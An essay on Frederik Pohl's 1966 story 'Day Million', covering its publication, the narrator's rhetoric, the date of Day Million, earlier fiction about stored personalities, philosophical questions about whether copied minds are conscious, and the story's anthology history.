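# Frederik Pohl's "Day Million" (1966): a love story between stored personalities

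## The story and its argument with the reader

"Day Million" is a science fiction story of about five printed pages by the American writer Frederik Pohl. It first appeared in 1966 in *Rogue*, a men's magazine, and is set more than seven centuries after its publication, on the millionth day of the Christian era. Its lovers, Don and Dora, marry by exchanging machine recordings of their personalities. They then part for good, and each enjoys the other's recording. The narrator addresses a reader he assumes will hate the story, and he spends much of it arguing with that reader.

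Pohl (1919–2013) was a science fiction fan, literary agent, editor and novelist. He made his name in the 1950s as a satirist, above all with *The Space Merchants* (1953), a novel he wrote with C. M. Kornbluth about a future dominated by advertising and effectively ruled by private corporations. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik*, he edited the magazines *Galaxy* and *If* from late 1961 to mid-1969, and *If* won the Hugo award for best magazine three times in those years. He was therefore editing two of the leading science fiction magazines when he wrote "Day Million", but he did not sell the story to either of them.

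"Day Million" first appeared in the February/March 1966 issue of *Rogue*, a magazine with ties to science fiction. William Hamling, who had published science fiction magazines himself, started *Rogue* in 1955, and SF Encyclopedia's *Hamling, William L* notes that it ran a lot of science fiction, along with columns by science fiction authors. Its staff later put its sales in the early 1960s at 200,000 copies a month, against a million for *Playboy*. The British magazine *SF Impulse* reprinted the story that October, as Worlds Without End's *Day Million* records. Anthologists began including it in 1967, and in 1970 Ballantine Books made it the title story of a paperback collection of ten. It is also in *The Best of Frederik Pohl* (1975), which has an afterword by Pohl on how he wrote the story and is available from Baen Books as an authorised ebook.

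### What happens

Dora is a dancer who performs in null gravity, in a style somewhere between contortion and classical ballet that makes her audiences pant. She is seven feet tall and smells of peanut butter, and she has a tail, a silky pelt and gill slits behind her ears. Her chromosomes are male. In her time, people can detect a child's aptitudes when the embryo is still a small ball of cells, and they help those aptitudes develop. They found that Dora had an aptitude for being a woman, and they made her one before birth. "Dora" is the narrator's abbreviation of her full name, a long code that ends in the number of a shade of green.

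On Day Million, Dora swims out of her house under the sea, rides a tube of water to the surface, shoots out in a plume of spray onto an elastic platform, and falls against a stranger. He is Don, short for Adonis, who is 187 years old and on his way to have his legs renewed. He has spent most of his life aboard starships, which go fast only if thirty-one male and seven genetically female crew members do certain things. Because this work exposes him to radiation, he wears a permanent skin of copper-coloured metal. A cadmium centrifuge pumps his blood, and filters recover oxygen from his wastes, so he moves his lungs only to speak. His eyes glow and his hands have seven fingers. He knows at once that he and Dora are meant for each other, and when he asks her to marry him, she says, "Wednesday."

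On Wednesday Dora and Don meet in an encoding room, each with a couple of friends to cheer them on. While the machines tape their identities, they smile, whisper and blush at their friends' jokes. Then they exchange the recordings, which Pohl calls "mathematical analogues", and Dora goes to her house and Don to his ship. The narrator calls it an idyll and says they lived happily ever after, or at any rate until they decided not to bother any more and died. He then adds, in a paragraph of its own, "Of course, they never set eyes on each other again."

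After that there is almost no plot. At home, Dora fits Don's analogue into a "symbol manipulator", the machine that runs the recording and feeds the experience to her brain. Don does the same with hers, sometimes in orbit round Arcturus and sometimes on a floating city a few hundred yards above her roof. He also has analogues of Diane, Rose and Alicia, because both lovers have exchanged analogues with others before and will again.

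### How the narrator argues

The opening sentence promises "a boy, a girl and a love story", but the narrator then admits that "none of it is true". The boy is 187, the girl is a boy, and the love story does not involve courtship as the reader understands it, which the narrator unkindly describes as a postponed urge to rape meeting a postponed instinct to submit. He still uses the familiar words for the rest of the story, because he has no others that the reader would follow. The opening also mixes its tenses. The day "will be" about a thousand years from now, but on it there "were" a boy and a girl, so the future is told in the past tense of a fairy tale.

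Pohl uses the method most neatly with the word "bronze". The narrator introduces Don as tall, muscular, bronze and exciting, as a magazine romance might describe its hero. A paragraph later he mentions Don's metal skin and says he has already told the reader about it, "but you probably thought I meant he was sunburned." The description was true, but readers supplied the suntan from other heroes they had read about. Now they have to take it back, and may start to wonder what else they have supplied. "Marry" works the same way over a longer stretch. There is a proposal, a promise "like a caress", a date, a ceremony and friends making jokes. Because all this is familiar, readers naturally assume that the couple will live together, though nobody has said so. Pohl leaves that assumption uncorrected until the single line about the couple never meeting again.

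The narrator speaks the reader's part as well as his own. He expects the reader to be furious on learning that the girl is a boy ("How angrily you recoil from the page!") and to ask, with a slur, who wants to read about two homosexuals. The narrator tells him to calm down and describes Dora's body in the style of a stock list. The body is female, which should settle the complaint, but it also has a tail, a pelt and gills, and the reader recoils again. The narrator then makes a wager, shrewdly chosen for a men's magazine, that any normal male who spent an hour in a room with her would do anything to get her into bed.

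The narrator gives reasons only after this, in the form of comparisons. We send a musical child to the Juilliard School, the narrator argues, so we should also help a child with a gift for being a woman. People in Dora's day fuss about the practice roughly as much as we fuss about filling a tooth, and less than we do about a hearing aid. The narrator adds that women who are genetically male already exist, mostly without knowing it, and that the next woman the reader admires in the street may be one of them. Within about a page, Dora's sex has gone from an outrage to something the reader may already have encountered.

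The narrator also uses the reader's presumed boredom to skip explanations. He despairs of explaining what Don does for a living, says that Don "contemplated options" while a woman at the next station "preferred selections", and then breaks off on the grounds that the reader plainly doesn't care. He drops the tour of Don's stars and planets for the same reason. A science fiction writer of 1966 would normally have had to make the starship sound plausible. Pohl avoids this by having the narrator claim that the reader isn't interested, which is one reason he can fit a whole civilisation into five pages.

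After the wedding the narrator claims to see his reader, and describes him. He eats charcoal-broiled steak, scratches a bunion with one hand while holding the story in the other, and gets up to put fresh ice in a stale drink while the stereo plays d'Indy or Thelonious Monk. The narrator later adds Scotch, a Relaxacizer chair, aftershave, a little red car, a desk job, and nights spent chasing women. *Playboy* and its rivals were selling to this kind of man, and in February 1966 he very likely was reading the story. The description fits the story's readers in *SF Impulse* less well, because anyone who bought a science fiction magazine had already read about gills and mechanical hearts and was less likely to need calming.

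The narrator's pronouns change at this point, which is easy to miss. While explaining Dora, he sides with his audience. He asks "Wouldn't we?" of the parents who help their children's aptitudes along, and he talks of "our own time". After the wedding "we" disappears. The reader is now Dora's remote ancestor, "a pretty primordial sort of brute", and the narrator no longer counts himself among the brutes, though he still describes her world by reference to Crisco and James Bond. Lester del Rey, who chose the stories for *The Best of Frederik Pohl*, wrote in his introduction that Pohl, however sardonic, feels himself part of the cultures he satirises. That is true of the first half of "Day Million" but not the second.

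The imagined reader's objections get cruder as the narrator goes on. He grunts that people wouldn't live like that and asks what kind of love-making this is. The narrator replies that Dora's pleasures surpass anything in "real life", that the brain feels and the body only passes impulses along, and that Dora doesn't care what the reader thinks. This reader is a weak opponent, since Pohl allows him disgust and disbelief but never a considered question, so beating him proves little about Don and Dora.

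The reader's last protest is that it all looks crazy to him. The narrator stops defending the couple and ends the story by asking how the reader, with his lotion and his little red car, would look to Attila the Hun or to Tiglath-Pileser, a name shared by several kings of Assyria. Until this question, the reader has only looked from 1966 towards the future, and now he has to imagine how two conquerors from the past would see him. He can hardly deny that they would find him absurd. Once he admits this, his calling Dora's life crazy shows only how distant it is from his own, not how well she lives.

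### When Day Million falls

Attila died in 453, about fifteen hundred years before the issue of *Rogue*. Dora is only half as far away in the other direction. If 1 January of year 1 is day 1 and the modern calendar applies throughout, every 400 years contain 146,097 days, so the end of the year 2400 is day 876,582. The next 337 years, 81 of them leap years, add 123,086 days and bring the count to 999,668 at the end of 2737. Day 1,000,000 is therefore the 332nd day of 2738, which is Monday, 28 November. When Dora answers "Wednesday", she is asking Don to wait two days.

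The narrator places Day Million "about a thousand" years away at the start and "a thousand years from now" near the end. New Year's Day 1966 was day 717,702, so Day Million was about 282,300 days, or 773 years, away. Pohl seems to have been content with an estimate, and the narrator's guess at the current date suggests where it came from. The narrator asks whether it is now the six or seven hundred thousandth day after Christ. Day Million is about 820 years after day 700,000 and nearly 1,100 years after day 600,000, so a thousand years falls within that range.

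The shorter figure makes the narrator's claim more extravagant. Dora lives as far after 1966 as 1193, the year after the Third Crusade ended, lies before it. A crusader would seem strange to the man in the Relaxacizer chair, but he had the same body. Yet the narrator insists that Dora is further removed from her reader than the reader is from the australopithecines, the small-brained African relatives of early humans. He puts them five thousand centuries back, though their known fossils are all more than twice that old. The shape of progress is supposed to close the gap. He describes it as an accelerating and maybe exponential curve, very slow to start and then like a bomb, whose fuse has barely caught in 1966. He offers no evidence for the curve, only a string of things that Dora can do, such as spending more energy than the whole of Portugal on a half-hour's whim. But the setting depends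 on the curve, because if change came at a steady rate, seven or eight centuries would not be nearly enough to produce her.

### How Pohl came to write it

Pohl thought of the title "Day Million" first, then the date, then the characters. In the afterword to the 1975 collection, written in 1974, he discusses two questions students asked when he lectured at colleges, which were how he knows when a story is ready to write and how long the writing takes. He uses "Day Million" to show why neither has a plain answer. He started writing it at about four one morning, since he liked to work at night, when fewer people interrupted him. He had a first draft by six, stopped for breakfast, put clean paper in the typewriter, and had the finished story in the post by nine. But parts of it had been "rattling around" in his head for a decade, so he gives the time as "five hours or ten years".

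Pohl says he didn't know that the story was ready. He wanted to write about the millionth day of the Christian era, and his loose ideas came together when he began to think about what such a day might be like. He admits he is somewhat embarrassed about why he wanted that particular day. He had an idea for a television series called *Day Million*, which shared only its name with the story, and he wrote the story chiefly to protect the title until somebody produced the series, which nobody did.

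Pohl was recalling this eight years later, and he told a good anecdote, so the hours may not be exact. The order of events is still believable. A story that began with a title and a round number would look like this one, a collection of separate ideas about the future held together by the narrator's voice. Writing it in a morning would also explain why nobody checked the thousand-year figure.

Pohl says in the same afterword that he seldom comments on his own fiction. If a story needs comment, he thinks the only fair course would be for the author to visit every reader in turn, and that it would be terrible to have to listen. This describes the narrator of "Day Million" rather well, though Pohl doesn't make the connection. He names two of the ideas that had waited ten years. One was that people might choose their gender. The other was that taped reproductions of people might replace the people,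 an idea he dates to when he first heard of what he calls "Turing's Paradox".

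## What the lovers exchange, and where the idea came from

In the finished story the taped reproductions have become a wedding custom, and Pohl says little about how it works. The taping leaves Don and Dora exactly as they were, and it evidently doesn't hurt or take much concentration, since they whisper and joke with their friends throughout.

To run Don's analogue on her symbol manipulator, Dora "hooks herself in and turns herself on". Pohl was writing for *Rogue* and surely meant the pun. The machine sends her brain the impulses that her hands and lips would send if Don were in the room. Don keeps Dora in what the narrator calls "the ferrite files", and he only has to command his own machine to fetch her and "bring her to life for him".

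Nobody in the story finds it odd that the encoding room can turn a person into mathematics for a machine to store, perhaps because the characters already use numbers to describe one another. Don's full name includes a "personality color-code" of 5290 angstroms and Dora's is 5314, both wavelengths of green light. The narrator explains that the small difference between the codes measures the affinity the two felt at first sight.

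The story's hardware was already common when Pohl wrote it. Ferrite is a magnetic ceramic made largely of iron oxide, and most computers of the 1960s kept their working memory in tiny ferrite rings threaded on a grid of wires. Each ring stored one binary digit as the direction in which a current had magnetised it. The ring kept the digit when the power was off, so a pattern could stay there until somebody called for it, much as Dora does. Engineers had been working on such memories for over a decade. The Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the 1954 WESCON Computer Sessions* (1954) include a paper on the "pulse responses" of ferrite cores and a session on analog devices, which represent one quantity by another that behaves in the same way.

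Pohl may have used "ferrite" loosely, since magnetic tape was also coated with iron oxide, and large files usually went on tape. Either way, people in 2738 store their spouses' personalities on 1966 equipment. Other writers of the time made the same kind of slip. *Computers*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, gives the example of John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959), where programs still come on packs of punched cards in 2044.

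### What Pohl leaves out

The narrator only once lists what an analogue contains, saying that Dora has Don's every "gesture, mannerism, nuance, touch of hand, thrill of intercourse, passion of kiss". These are all things a lover would notice or feel. The list doesn't include Don's opinions or his memories of nearly two centuries among the stars. The narrator never mentions Dora talking to the analogue, although she and Don whispered to each other all through the taping.

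The narrator mentions only two meetings between Don and Dora, once when she fell into his arms and once at the ceremony, and no kiss at either. Dora's machine therefore can't be playing back recordings of the kisses on the list. It has to work out how Don would kiss her and how he would respond to whatever she did next. So an analogue must be a working model of a person, even though Pohl's talk of taping suggests something closer to a film.

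The narrator doesn't say how much of the person the model includes. He never tells us whether an analogue thinks, or whether it enjoys or remembers the nights it provides. If it doesn't remember them, Don's analogue starts again from the moment of encoding every time Dora switches it on, and for the analogue it is always their wedding day. If it does, it remembers a long marriage that the original knows nothing about, and it will gradually become somebody else. The narrator calls Dora's analogue "eternal" and "incorruptible", which suggests a recording that never changes. But he is at his most lyrical in that sentence, and he may only mean that she won't age.

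It is also unclear whether an analogue knows what it is. Don knew what the machines were for when he entered the encoding room, so his copy could probably guess what it was if it shared his memories, but not if it had only his touch and mannerisms.

Pohl is clearer about survival. When the originals choose to die, the narrator treats their deaths as final. He doesn't suggest that Don is any less dead because Dora, or some other wife, still has him on file. In most later fiction about copied minds, surviving death would be the whole point of making the copy. Don and Dora could leave versions of themselves running permanently, but they seem uninterested in doing so.

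The lovers don't treat the copies as rare, either. Diane, Rose and Alicia presumably have Don on file too, which makes at least five of him, counting the original. If every marriage begins with a new taping, their copies are of a younger Don than Dora's.

### "Turing's Paradox"

Pohl doesn't explain what he meant by "Turing's Paradox" in the afterword that Baen Books reprints, and the phrase isn't the usual name for anything in the work of the British mathematician Alan Turing. Pohl probably meant the imitation game, which Turing described in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".

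Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could settle. In his game, a questioner puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man does his best to mislead. Turing then supposed that a machine took the man's place, and asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often as before. In the simpler version that most people know, the questioner has to tell a machine from a human being. Somebody retelling this could easily make it sound like a paradox, though strictly it isn't one, by asking how a man differs from a machine that nobody can distinguish from a man.

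This reading is an inference, and another of Turing's ideas also fits the machinery of "Day Million" rather well. In 1936 he described a universal machine, which reads a coded description of any other machine from a tape and then does what that machine would do. If the tape held a description of Don, the result would be something like his analogue. The imitation game still seems the more likely source, because Pohl spoke of reproductions that "replace the people", and the machine in the game has to replace a person without the questioner noticing.

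If Pohl did mean Turing's imitation game, that would help to explain the narrator's list. Turing's questioner judges by outward behaviour, and most of what Dora has on file is outward behaviour. An analogue would only need to be good enough to pass for the person, so Pohl would not need to say what went on inside it.

For the analogue, passing as Don is harder in one respect than passing Turing's test, because Turing's questioner sees only written words, while Dora experiences the whole person. Otherwise it is much easier, because Dora hardly knows Don and isn't trying to expose the machine. If the analogue kissed like someone else, she couldn't tell, and she never meets Don again, so she couldn't find out later.

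The game has another possible link with the story. Turing began with a man passing as a woman, so the opening of his paper contains both of Pohl's long-standing ideas, chosen gender and taped people. This may be a coincidence, since Pohl connected only the tapes with Turing, and popular accounts of the game often leave out the man and the woman.

Pohl's dates are a little loose. Ten years before "Day Million" would be 1956, but by his own account he wrote "The Tunnel under the World", which is full of copied people, in 1954. Perhaps he heard of Turing earlier than he remembered, or perhaps he was thinking of something narrower, a tape that takes the place of somebody you love, for which 1956 is about right. In "Happy Birthday, Dear Jesus" (1956), a department-store manager sleeps with a "dreamster" under his pillow. It has five hundred dreams on tape, including a harem and three of Charles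 II's mistresses. When he falls in love with a new employee, he finds the machine useless because she "was not on anybody's tape", whereas the encoding room in "Day Million" could have recorded her.

### Earlier people in machines

Pohl had plenty of company. By 1966, science fiction writers had been putting people into machines for decades, for several different reasons.

The oldest reason was to avoid dying. In Jones's *The Jameson Satellite* (1931), Professor Jameson arranges for his body to be preserved after death in a rocket orbiting the Earth, and a crew of aliens finds it forty million years later (HiLobrow, *Radium Age 100 (55)*, 2015). The aliens have already moved their own brains into metal heads, and they do the same with his. Because the machine holds his original brain, there is only ever one Jameson.

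Arthur C. Clarke replaced the brain with information in *The City and the Stars* (1956). The people of his city, Diaspar, can store whatever defines a particular human being and re-create the original from it. At any given time, Lampadius notes in *Immortality and Digital Rebirth in Science Fiction*, most of them are asleep in the city's Memory Banks, which keeps Diaspar from becoming overcrowded or stagnant. Lampadius also finds the idea outside fiction. In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought it "highly plausible" that one might telegraph the pattern of a man from one place to another.

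The Australian novelist Damien Broderick (2002), writing to a mailing list that was looking for the first uploaded mind in fiction, ruled out Clarke's novel as "just storing frozen patterns", because its sleepers do nothing until the city gives them bodies again. By that standard "Day Million" has a better claim, because an analogue does something while it is still a recording. But it does so only when its owner switches it on, and the rest of the time Dora's analogue is as inactive as the sleepers in Diaspar.

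Pohl had already written about people who copy others in order to use them. *The Tunnel Under the World* (Pohl, 1955) describes a chemical factory run by machines that each reproduce the "actual memory and mind" of a human being. A machine probes a skilled chemist's brain with electronic needles, turns the readings into charts and waves, and impresses the waves on a computer. The owners can then have a thousand copies of him working day and night. Pohl calls the results "electronic analogues of living brains", using the word "analogue" eleven years before he wrote about Don and Dora. Both stories use the hardware of their time, vacuum tubes in the first and ferrite in "Day Million".

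An explosion at the factory then kills everyone in the town. An advertising man copies the dead into miniature robots, builds them a replica of the town on a table top, and tests sales campaigns on them. Every night his staff erase the day from the robots' memories, so that for them every morning is 15 June and the advertisements are always new. The hero, Guy Burckhardt, thinks and suffers, and has no idea that he is a copy until another robot tells him. Pohl had therefore already explored most of the questions he leaves open in "Day Million": whether a copy has thoughts, what it remembers and whether it knows what it is. He could hardly have overlooked them in 1966. A single line from Don's analogue would have raised them all and made it very difficult to keep calling the marriage an idyll.

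As an editor, he had also seen other writers' versions of the idea. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload* doesn't include "Day Million", but it lists early examples going back to 1943, when Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore wrote about a computer that takes on a suicidal man's despair and broadcasts it. It also lists Cordwainer Smith's "Think Blue, Count Two", in which several human personalities are imprinted on a computer built around a mouse's brain. Pohl was running *Galaxy* when the magazine published that story in February 1963.

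The exchange was the new part of Pohl's idea. He did not invent the stored personality, and he had already used most of the other parts himself. Jameson and the citizens of Diaspar go into storage for their own sake, while the chemist and the dead of the town are stored for somebody else's profit. Don and Dora are both alive and willing, and they give each other recordings of themselves. Nobody in the earlier stories gives a copy as a present. John Crowley's *Engine Summer* (1979) comes closer. Its hero ends up in a recording device so that other people can experience his life, but they experience it as him, whereas Dora stays herself and has Don for company.

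Pohl soon returned to stored personalities in "The Schematic Man", this time focusing on the worries of the person being stored. A man codes himself into a computer, bit by bit, until he begins to suspect that he is living inside it. Unlike the lovers in "Day Million", he has no partner to activate his recording. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates the story to the January 1969 issue of *Playboy*, while other listings give 1968. Both may be right, since magazines commonly put January issues on sale in December. Ballantine's 1970 collection includes both stories.

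## Whether Don and Dora have love or only recordings

The narrator is certain that the exchange makes a real marriage. He says that Dora "loves Don very much" and treats any question about it as a sign that the reader is slow. His arguments are better than his rudeness suggests, but he scatters them among the insults.

### The narrator's case

Before any machine appears, the narrator argues that most of what people find sexy is symbolic. He concedes that Dora's dancing is sexy only "in a symbolic way", but he thinks the same of nearly everything else people call sexy, except perhaps an exhibitionist's open fly. Her audiences pant at movements that merely suggest sex, and he says the reader would too. A reader who accepts this, especially one who has just bought a men's magazine, has less reason to object later to the "symbol manipulator" or to Dora keeping a lover in "symbolic-mathematical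 form".

This shows that desire doesn't need a body within reach. But a man can desire a photograph without thinking he is married to it, and the narrator needs to defend a marriage. He also changes the meaning of "symbol". A dance is symbolic because the people watching understand what it suggests. The symbols in Dora's machine are code that she never reads. They give her the sensation of someone touching her, so her evenings at home are, if anything, less symbolic than her work.

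The claim that "it is the brain that feels" is a stronger reason to think Don and Dora have love. The narrator explains that hands, lips and genitals are only receptors that pass impulses along, and that pleasure or pain arises when the brain interprets them. A machine that supplies the same impulses should therefore give the person the same experience. Don also has a reason to prefer the machine, because his flesh is so heavily altered that sex in person "wouldn't really be much fun".

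The narrator's account of sensation is hard to fault. Many people who have lost a leg still feel pain in the missing foot, which could hardly happen if the feeling took place in the foot. The narrator can reasonably conclude that Dora's pleasure is real. But whether she and Don are making love depends on Don as well as on her brain. A clever recording of a friend might sound exactly like a call from that friend, but the friend would be talking to you only during the call.

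The narrator challenges the reader's disgust with the comparison to Attila the Hun. Progress accelerates, so people should expect the customs of a distant future to revolt them, whether or not anything is wrong with those customs. That is a good reason to distrust a first reaction, but it doesn't help in deciding what to think afterwards, since it would equally excuse cruel customs, including Attila's. "Progress" also suggests improvement, whereas the narrator's examples, such as remoulding a crater on the Moon to pass a slow half-hour, show only that people have become more powerful.

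The argument about disgust works best as a supplement to the one about the brain. If the machine loses nothing, the reader's strong feeling that it does needs explaining. The narrator can explain it by saying that the reader was born too early, but that explanation depends on the claim that nothing is lost.

### "Souls in Silicon"

Pohl returned to that claim twenty-seven years later in *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), a nonfiction article he wrote with the roboticist Hans Moravec for the November issue of *OMNI*. The article describes how a dying person might move into a computer. It retells *The Jameson Satellite* but doesn't mention "Day Million".

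Pohl and Moravec's patient, whom they call "you", is nearly ninety and has six months to live. His doctor offers him a "mind transplant". Surgeons expose the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that carries information between the two halves of the brain, and computer specialists slide a fine comb into it. The comb has a hundred thousand tines with a hundred thousand connections each, or ten billion connections in all. Pohl and Moravec put the number of fibres at half a billion, so there are about twenty connections for each fibre. The operation takes eight hours and destroys nothing.

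At first, the computer attached to the comb only relays and records the traffic between the two hemispheres. From this record it gradually builds a model of the patient's brain activity. When the model is nearly complete, the computer starts to insert its own messages, strong enough to override the normal traffic if necessary. The patient wears the computer as a helmet and goes back to work with a much better memory. As his brain deteriorates, the computer takes over its functions, and when the brain dies, his mind carries on in the machine.

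Like the narrator of "Day Million", Pohl and Moravec let "you", here a patient, raise the objections, though they are far more polite to him. He asks whether this is really living, whether he will still feel a lover's caress, and what will happen to his sex life. They promise him artificial sensors for touch and tell him not to worry about sex. They say he experiences everything in his brain, so a computer that has learned how his brain works can create any sensual input he likes. The narrator says nearly the same about Don. Yet Pohl and Moravec have just told the patient that his brain doesn't feel anything, because it is "blind, deaf, and without sensation". The two statements are compatible if "feel" here means "detect", since the brain can need sense organs to detect a caress and still be where the caress is experienced.

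They admit that the procedure needs much more development. The comb would not directly reach some important parts of the brain, including the brainstem and the cerebellum, and nerve impulses are partly chemical, so engineers couldn't simply wire nerves to a computer. They offer no evidence that pleasure would survive the move, beyond their general claim about where experience happens. The article shows that Pohl was willing to argue the point outside fiction, but it adds little support for it.

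In their article, Pohl and Moravec write that the pleasures the computer creates carry no risk of disease, pregnancy or a jealous lover, since they all take place in the patient's mind. But they suggest that a patient who is determined to be monogamous wait until his wife can join him in storage. In the meantime he might operate a kind of puppet that people could touch and embrace. They don't suggest that he make do with a recording of her. Their machine continues the life of a dying person, who then has friends and colleagues there for company, whereas in "Day Million" the people stay outside the machine and each puts a copy of the other into it. So in 1993 Pohl still believed that a computer could supply every pleasure, but he and Moravec assumed that a devoted husband would want his actual wife.

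### What the reader could have answered

The imagined reader of "Day Million" asks, "what the hell kind of love-making is this?" The narrator replies that Dora's ecstasies are as passionate as those of James Bond's lady spies. With this the narrator explains how much Dora enjoys herself, but the reader could fairly ask what her enjoyment has to do with Don.

Nothing Dora does with the analogue reaches Don. She might confide in it or lose her temper with it, and he would never know. If one of them died, the other could go on enjoying the recording for years without finding out. The narrator says only that they never set eyes on each other again, so perhaps they write or call, but he mentions no messages. Distance doesn't explain the silence. A recording may be the best Don can do when he is orbiting Arcturus, which the narrator puts at fifty light-years away, but he also uses it when he is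 only a few hundred yards above Dora's house.

The recordings must also go out of date, because each preserves a person as he or she was on one particular Wednesday. Don was on his way to have his legs renewed when the couple met, and Dora has already had her body altered so that she can breathe water. Since both change themselves so readily, they will presumably go on changing, and neither will learn what the other has become.

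Another difficulty is that an "incorruptible" partner may be unable to refuse. Dora could have turned Don down when he proposed, which is partly why her answer was worth having. Don's analogue doesn't seem able to turn her down, since she only has to switch on the machine "and she has him". If the analogue is an accurate model of Don, it should sometimes be bored, cross, or not in the mood. Yet when Don runs his copy of Dora, the two carry on "tirelessly" all night. Perhaps the machine leaves out the moods in which a person would refuse, in which case each is married to an edited version of the other. Or the analogues may sometimes refuse without the narrator mentioning it, but even then they could not leave.

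Fiction Writers Review's *Post-love Stories We Love* argues that what we don't know about people lets us fall in love with them over and over again. The essayist, who had shared a house in Seattle with people who were all using the dating site OkCupid, treats Pohl's analogue as a perfected version of the site's matching algorithm that would capture a person's full self. The essayist calls the resulting world "both ideal and frightening" and asks readers to imagine never learning anything new about someone they love.

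That objection is serious for a very long marriage, but it wouldn't apply at the start. Dora has met Don only twice, so she can own a complete recording of him without knowing what is in it. If the analogue contains all 187 years of his life, she could keep discovering things about him for decades. If it contains little more than his touch and his mannerisms, she will run out much sooner. In either case she can't learn anything that happens to Don after the wedding.

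Readers have disagreed about how seriously to take the romance. In his introduction to *The Best of Frederik Pohl*, Lester del Rey accepted that "Day Million" is a love story and said he found nothing old in it. SF Encyclopedia describes Pohl's stories of the 1950s and 1960s as mostly satires with a touch of black comedy, and a reader who knew them might well suspect that "happily ever after" is a joke. City Tech OpenLab's *RWA2* has student responses, due in February 2017, from a science fiction course at New York City College of Technology. One student took the couple's separation to mean that true love "can transcend anything". Another thought the story reduced love to the moment of falling in love, with no shared life afterward.

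The students' views are easier to reconcile than they look. Dora can love Don without ever hearing from him, just as a widow can go on loving her husband, and none of the objections above shows that she doesn't. But the couple do nothing together, and the fact that the arrangement is mutual doesn't change that. Two people who write to each other every night but never post the letters aren't corresponding. The narrator's wording is also a little uneven. After the wedding he says that Dora loves Don, but he says only that Don "has Dora".

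### One evening at Dora's

Suppose Dora comes home from work, fits Don's analogue into the machine and switches it on. Pohl makes clear that she enjoys it intensely, that she loves the man in the recording, and that he gave it to her willingly. But Don himself is somewhere else, and Pohl leaves open whether playing the recording counts as being with someone.

The narrator's language supports both readings. When it is Don's turn, he can "rescue" Dora from the files and bring her to life, "and there she is", as though she had walked into the room. But a few lines later the narrator uses "analogue" four times in one sentence, for the cuddling, the kissing, the ardent hours and Dora herself. The word distinguishes the recordings from the real thing, even as the narrator insists that the difference doesn't matter.

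The problem is clearer if we separate two questions, as the philosopher David Chalmers does in *Mind Uploading* (2014). If someone copies their mind into a computer, will the upload be conscious, and will it be the same person? The answers can differ, because a perfect twin of Chalmers would be conscious in just the way he is, but if somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive.

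Someone whose brain will be destroyed in the copying survives only if the copy is conscious and is really the same person. Don doesn't depend on either, because he walks out of the encoding room alive. Chalmers imagines a similar case, in which Dave survives the copying as BioDave while a computer runs his copy, DigiDave. He says it is natural to think that BioDave is the real Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions, while DigiDave has some rights but not those. In Pohl's story, the original Don keeps his ship, but the copy gets all the evenings with his wife. The question of whether the copy is conscious comes first, because if it isn't, Dora is spending those evenings with no one. If it is, whether the copy is really Don affects whom she is spending them with.

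Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. According to what Chalmers calls biological theories, no nonbiological system can be conscious. Functionalists think the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of, and Chalmers leans towards their view. He asks us to imagine replacing a brain bit by bit with components that do exactly the same job, so that the person behaves normally throughout. It seems very unlikely that consciousness would vanish when one tiny part was replaced, or fade away while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that it would most probably remain.

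Chalmers's argument applies to a copy that duplicates the workings of the brain, part by part. Pohl never says that an analogue does this. The narrator mostly lists outward behaviour, and a machine might reproduce all of that without being organised anything like Don's brain. A reader could therefore agree with Chalmers about uploads and still doubt that the analogue in Dora's machine is conscious.

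If Don's analogue feels nothing, Dora has a wonderful evening alone. The original Don may love her, but he isn't taking part, and he may be spending the same evening with his recording of Rose. The arrangement harms nobody, and the narrator's claims about pleasure are still true. But the analogue doesn't love Dora back, and "they lived happily ever after" means that she and Don are happy separately.

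If the analogue is conscious, Dora has more than a recording. Her companion may remember falling in love with her two days before the taping, and he can love her back, even if he is strictly a second Don. But his position is much worse than hers. He exists only when she wants him. He can't visit his friends, return to the stars or end the marriage, and if she tires of him he may never wake again. The original Don agreed to all this and then went back to his ship.

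People who marry sometimes change their minds, so an arrangement that gives one partner no way to act on a change of mind is objectionable whoever agreed to it. This applies even if the copy of Don agreed too, as one could argue, since he has the same past as the original and may remember saying yes. Whether the copy is Don or somebody new matters a little here, because it determines whether Don made the promise for himself or for a stranger.

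Much then depends on whether the analogue remembers its evenings with Dora. If it forgets them, her husband is probably always glad to see her. This is the closest the couple could come to the narrator's idyll, but he would never know her better than he did on their wedding day. If he remembers, he can get to know her, but he may also come to want to leave.

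## How readers and editors have used the story

"Day Million" won no prize when it came out. According to SF Encyclopedia, Pohl's only award for short fiction before 1986 was for "The Meeting", a posthumous collaboration with Kornbluth. But editors kept reprinting "Day Million". Worlds Without End and the bibliographical site Author Wars together list more than two dozen anthologies that include it, along with translations into at least seven languages.

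### The editors' choices

In 1967, Donald Wollheim and Terry Carr chose the story for *World's Best Science Fiction: 1967*, and Brian Aldiss and Harry Harrison chose it for *Nebula Award Stories Two*, a companion to the prize that American science fiction writers give each other. *"Day Million" by Frederik Pohl* (2024), a blog post, points out that the story apparently hadn't made the cut for the prize, so Aldiss and Harrison must have wanted it for its own sake. The blogger suspects they saw it as part of the New Wave, the 1960s movement that brought literary experiment and franker sex into science fiction.

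Wollheim and Carr's selection shows that redesigned bodies, love at a distance and manufactured experience were less unusual in 1966 than Pohl's narrator pretends. Science Fiction Ruminations (2017), a review site for older science fiction, goes through the book story by story. In Roger Zelazny's "The Keys to December", a man genetically modified for life on a cold planet grows up alone in a tank and falls in love with another of his kind over an electronic link. Philip K. Dick's "We Can Remember It for You Wholesale" is about a company that sells artificial memories. None of the book's other narrators confronts the reader as Pohl's does.

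Pohl repeatedly put the story forward. For *SF: Authors' Choice* (1968), Harrison asked writers for a favourite among their own stories or one they thought people had overlooked, preferably one that no anthology had yet used. Pohl gave him "Day Million", although it had just appeared in two anthologies. He chose it again in the 1980s, when the editor Josh Pachter asked more than a hundred writers for their best, favourite or most representative story. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Authors' Choices*, which records these selections, also lists a third book, from 1999, in which writers had to choose somebody else's story and the novelist Joe Haldeman chose "Day Million".

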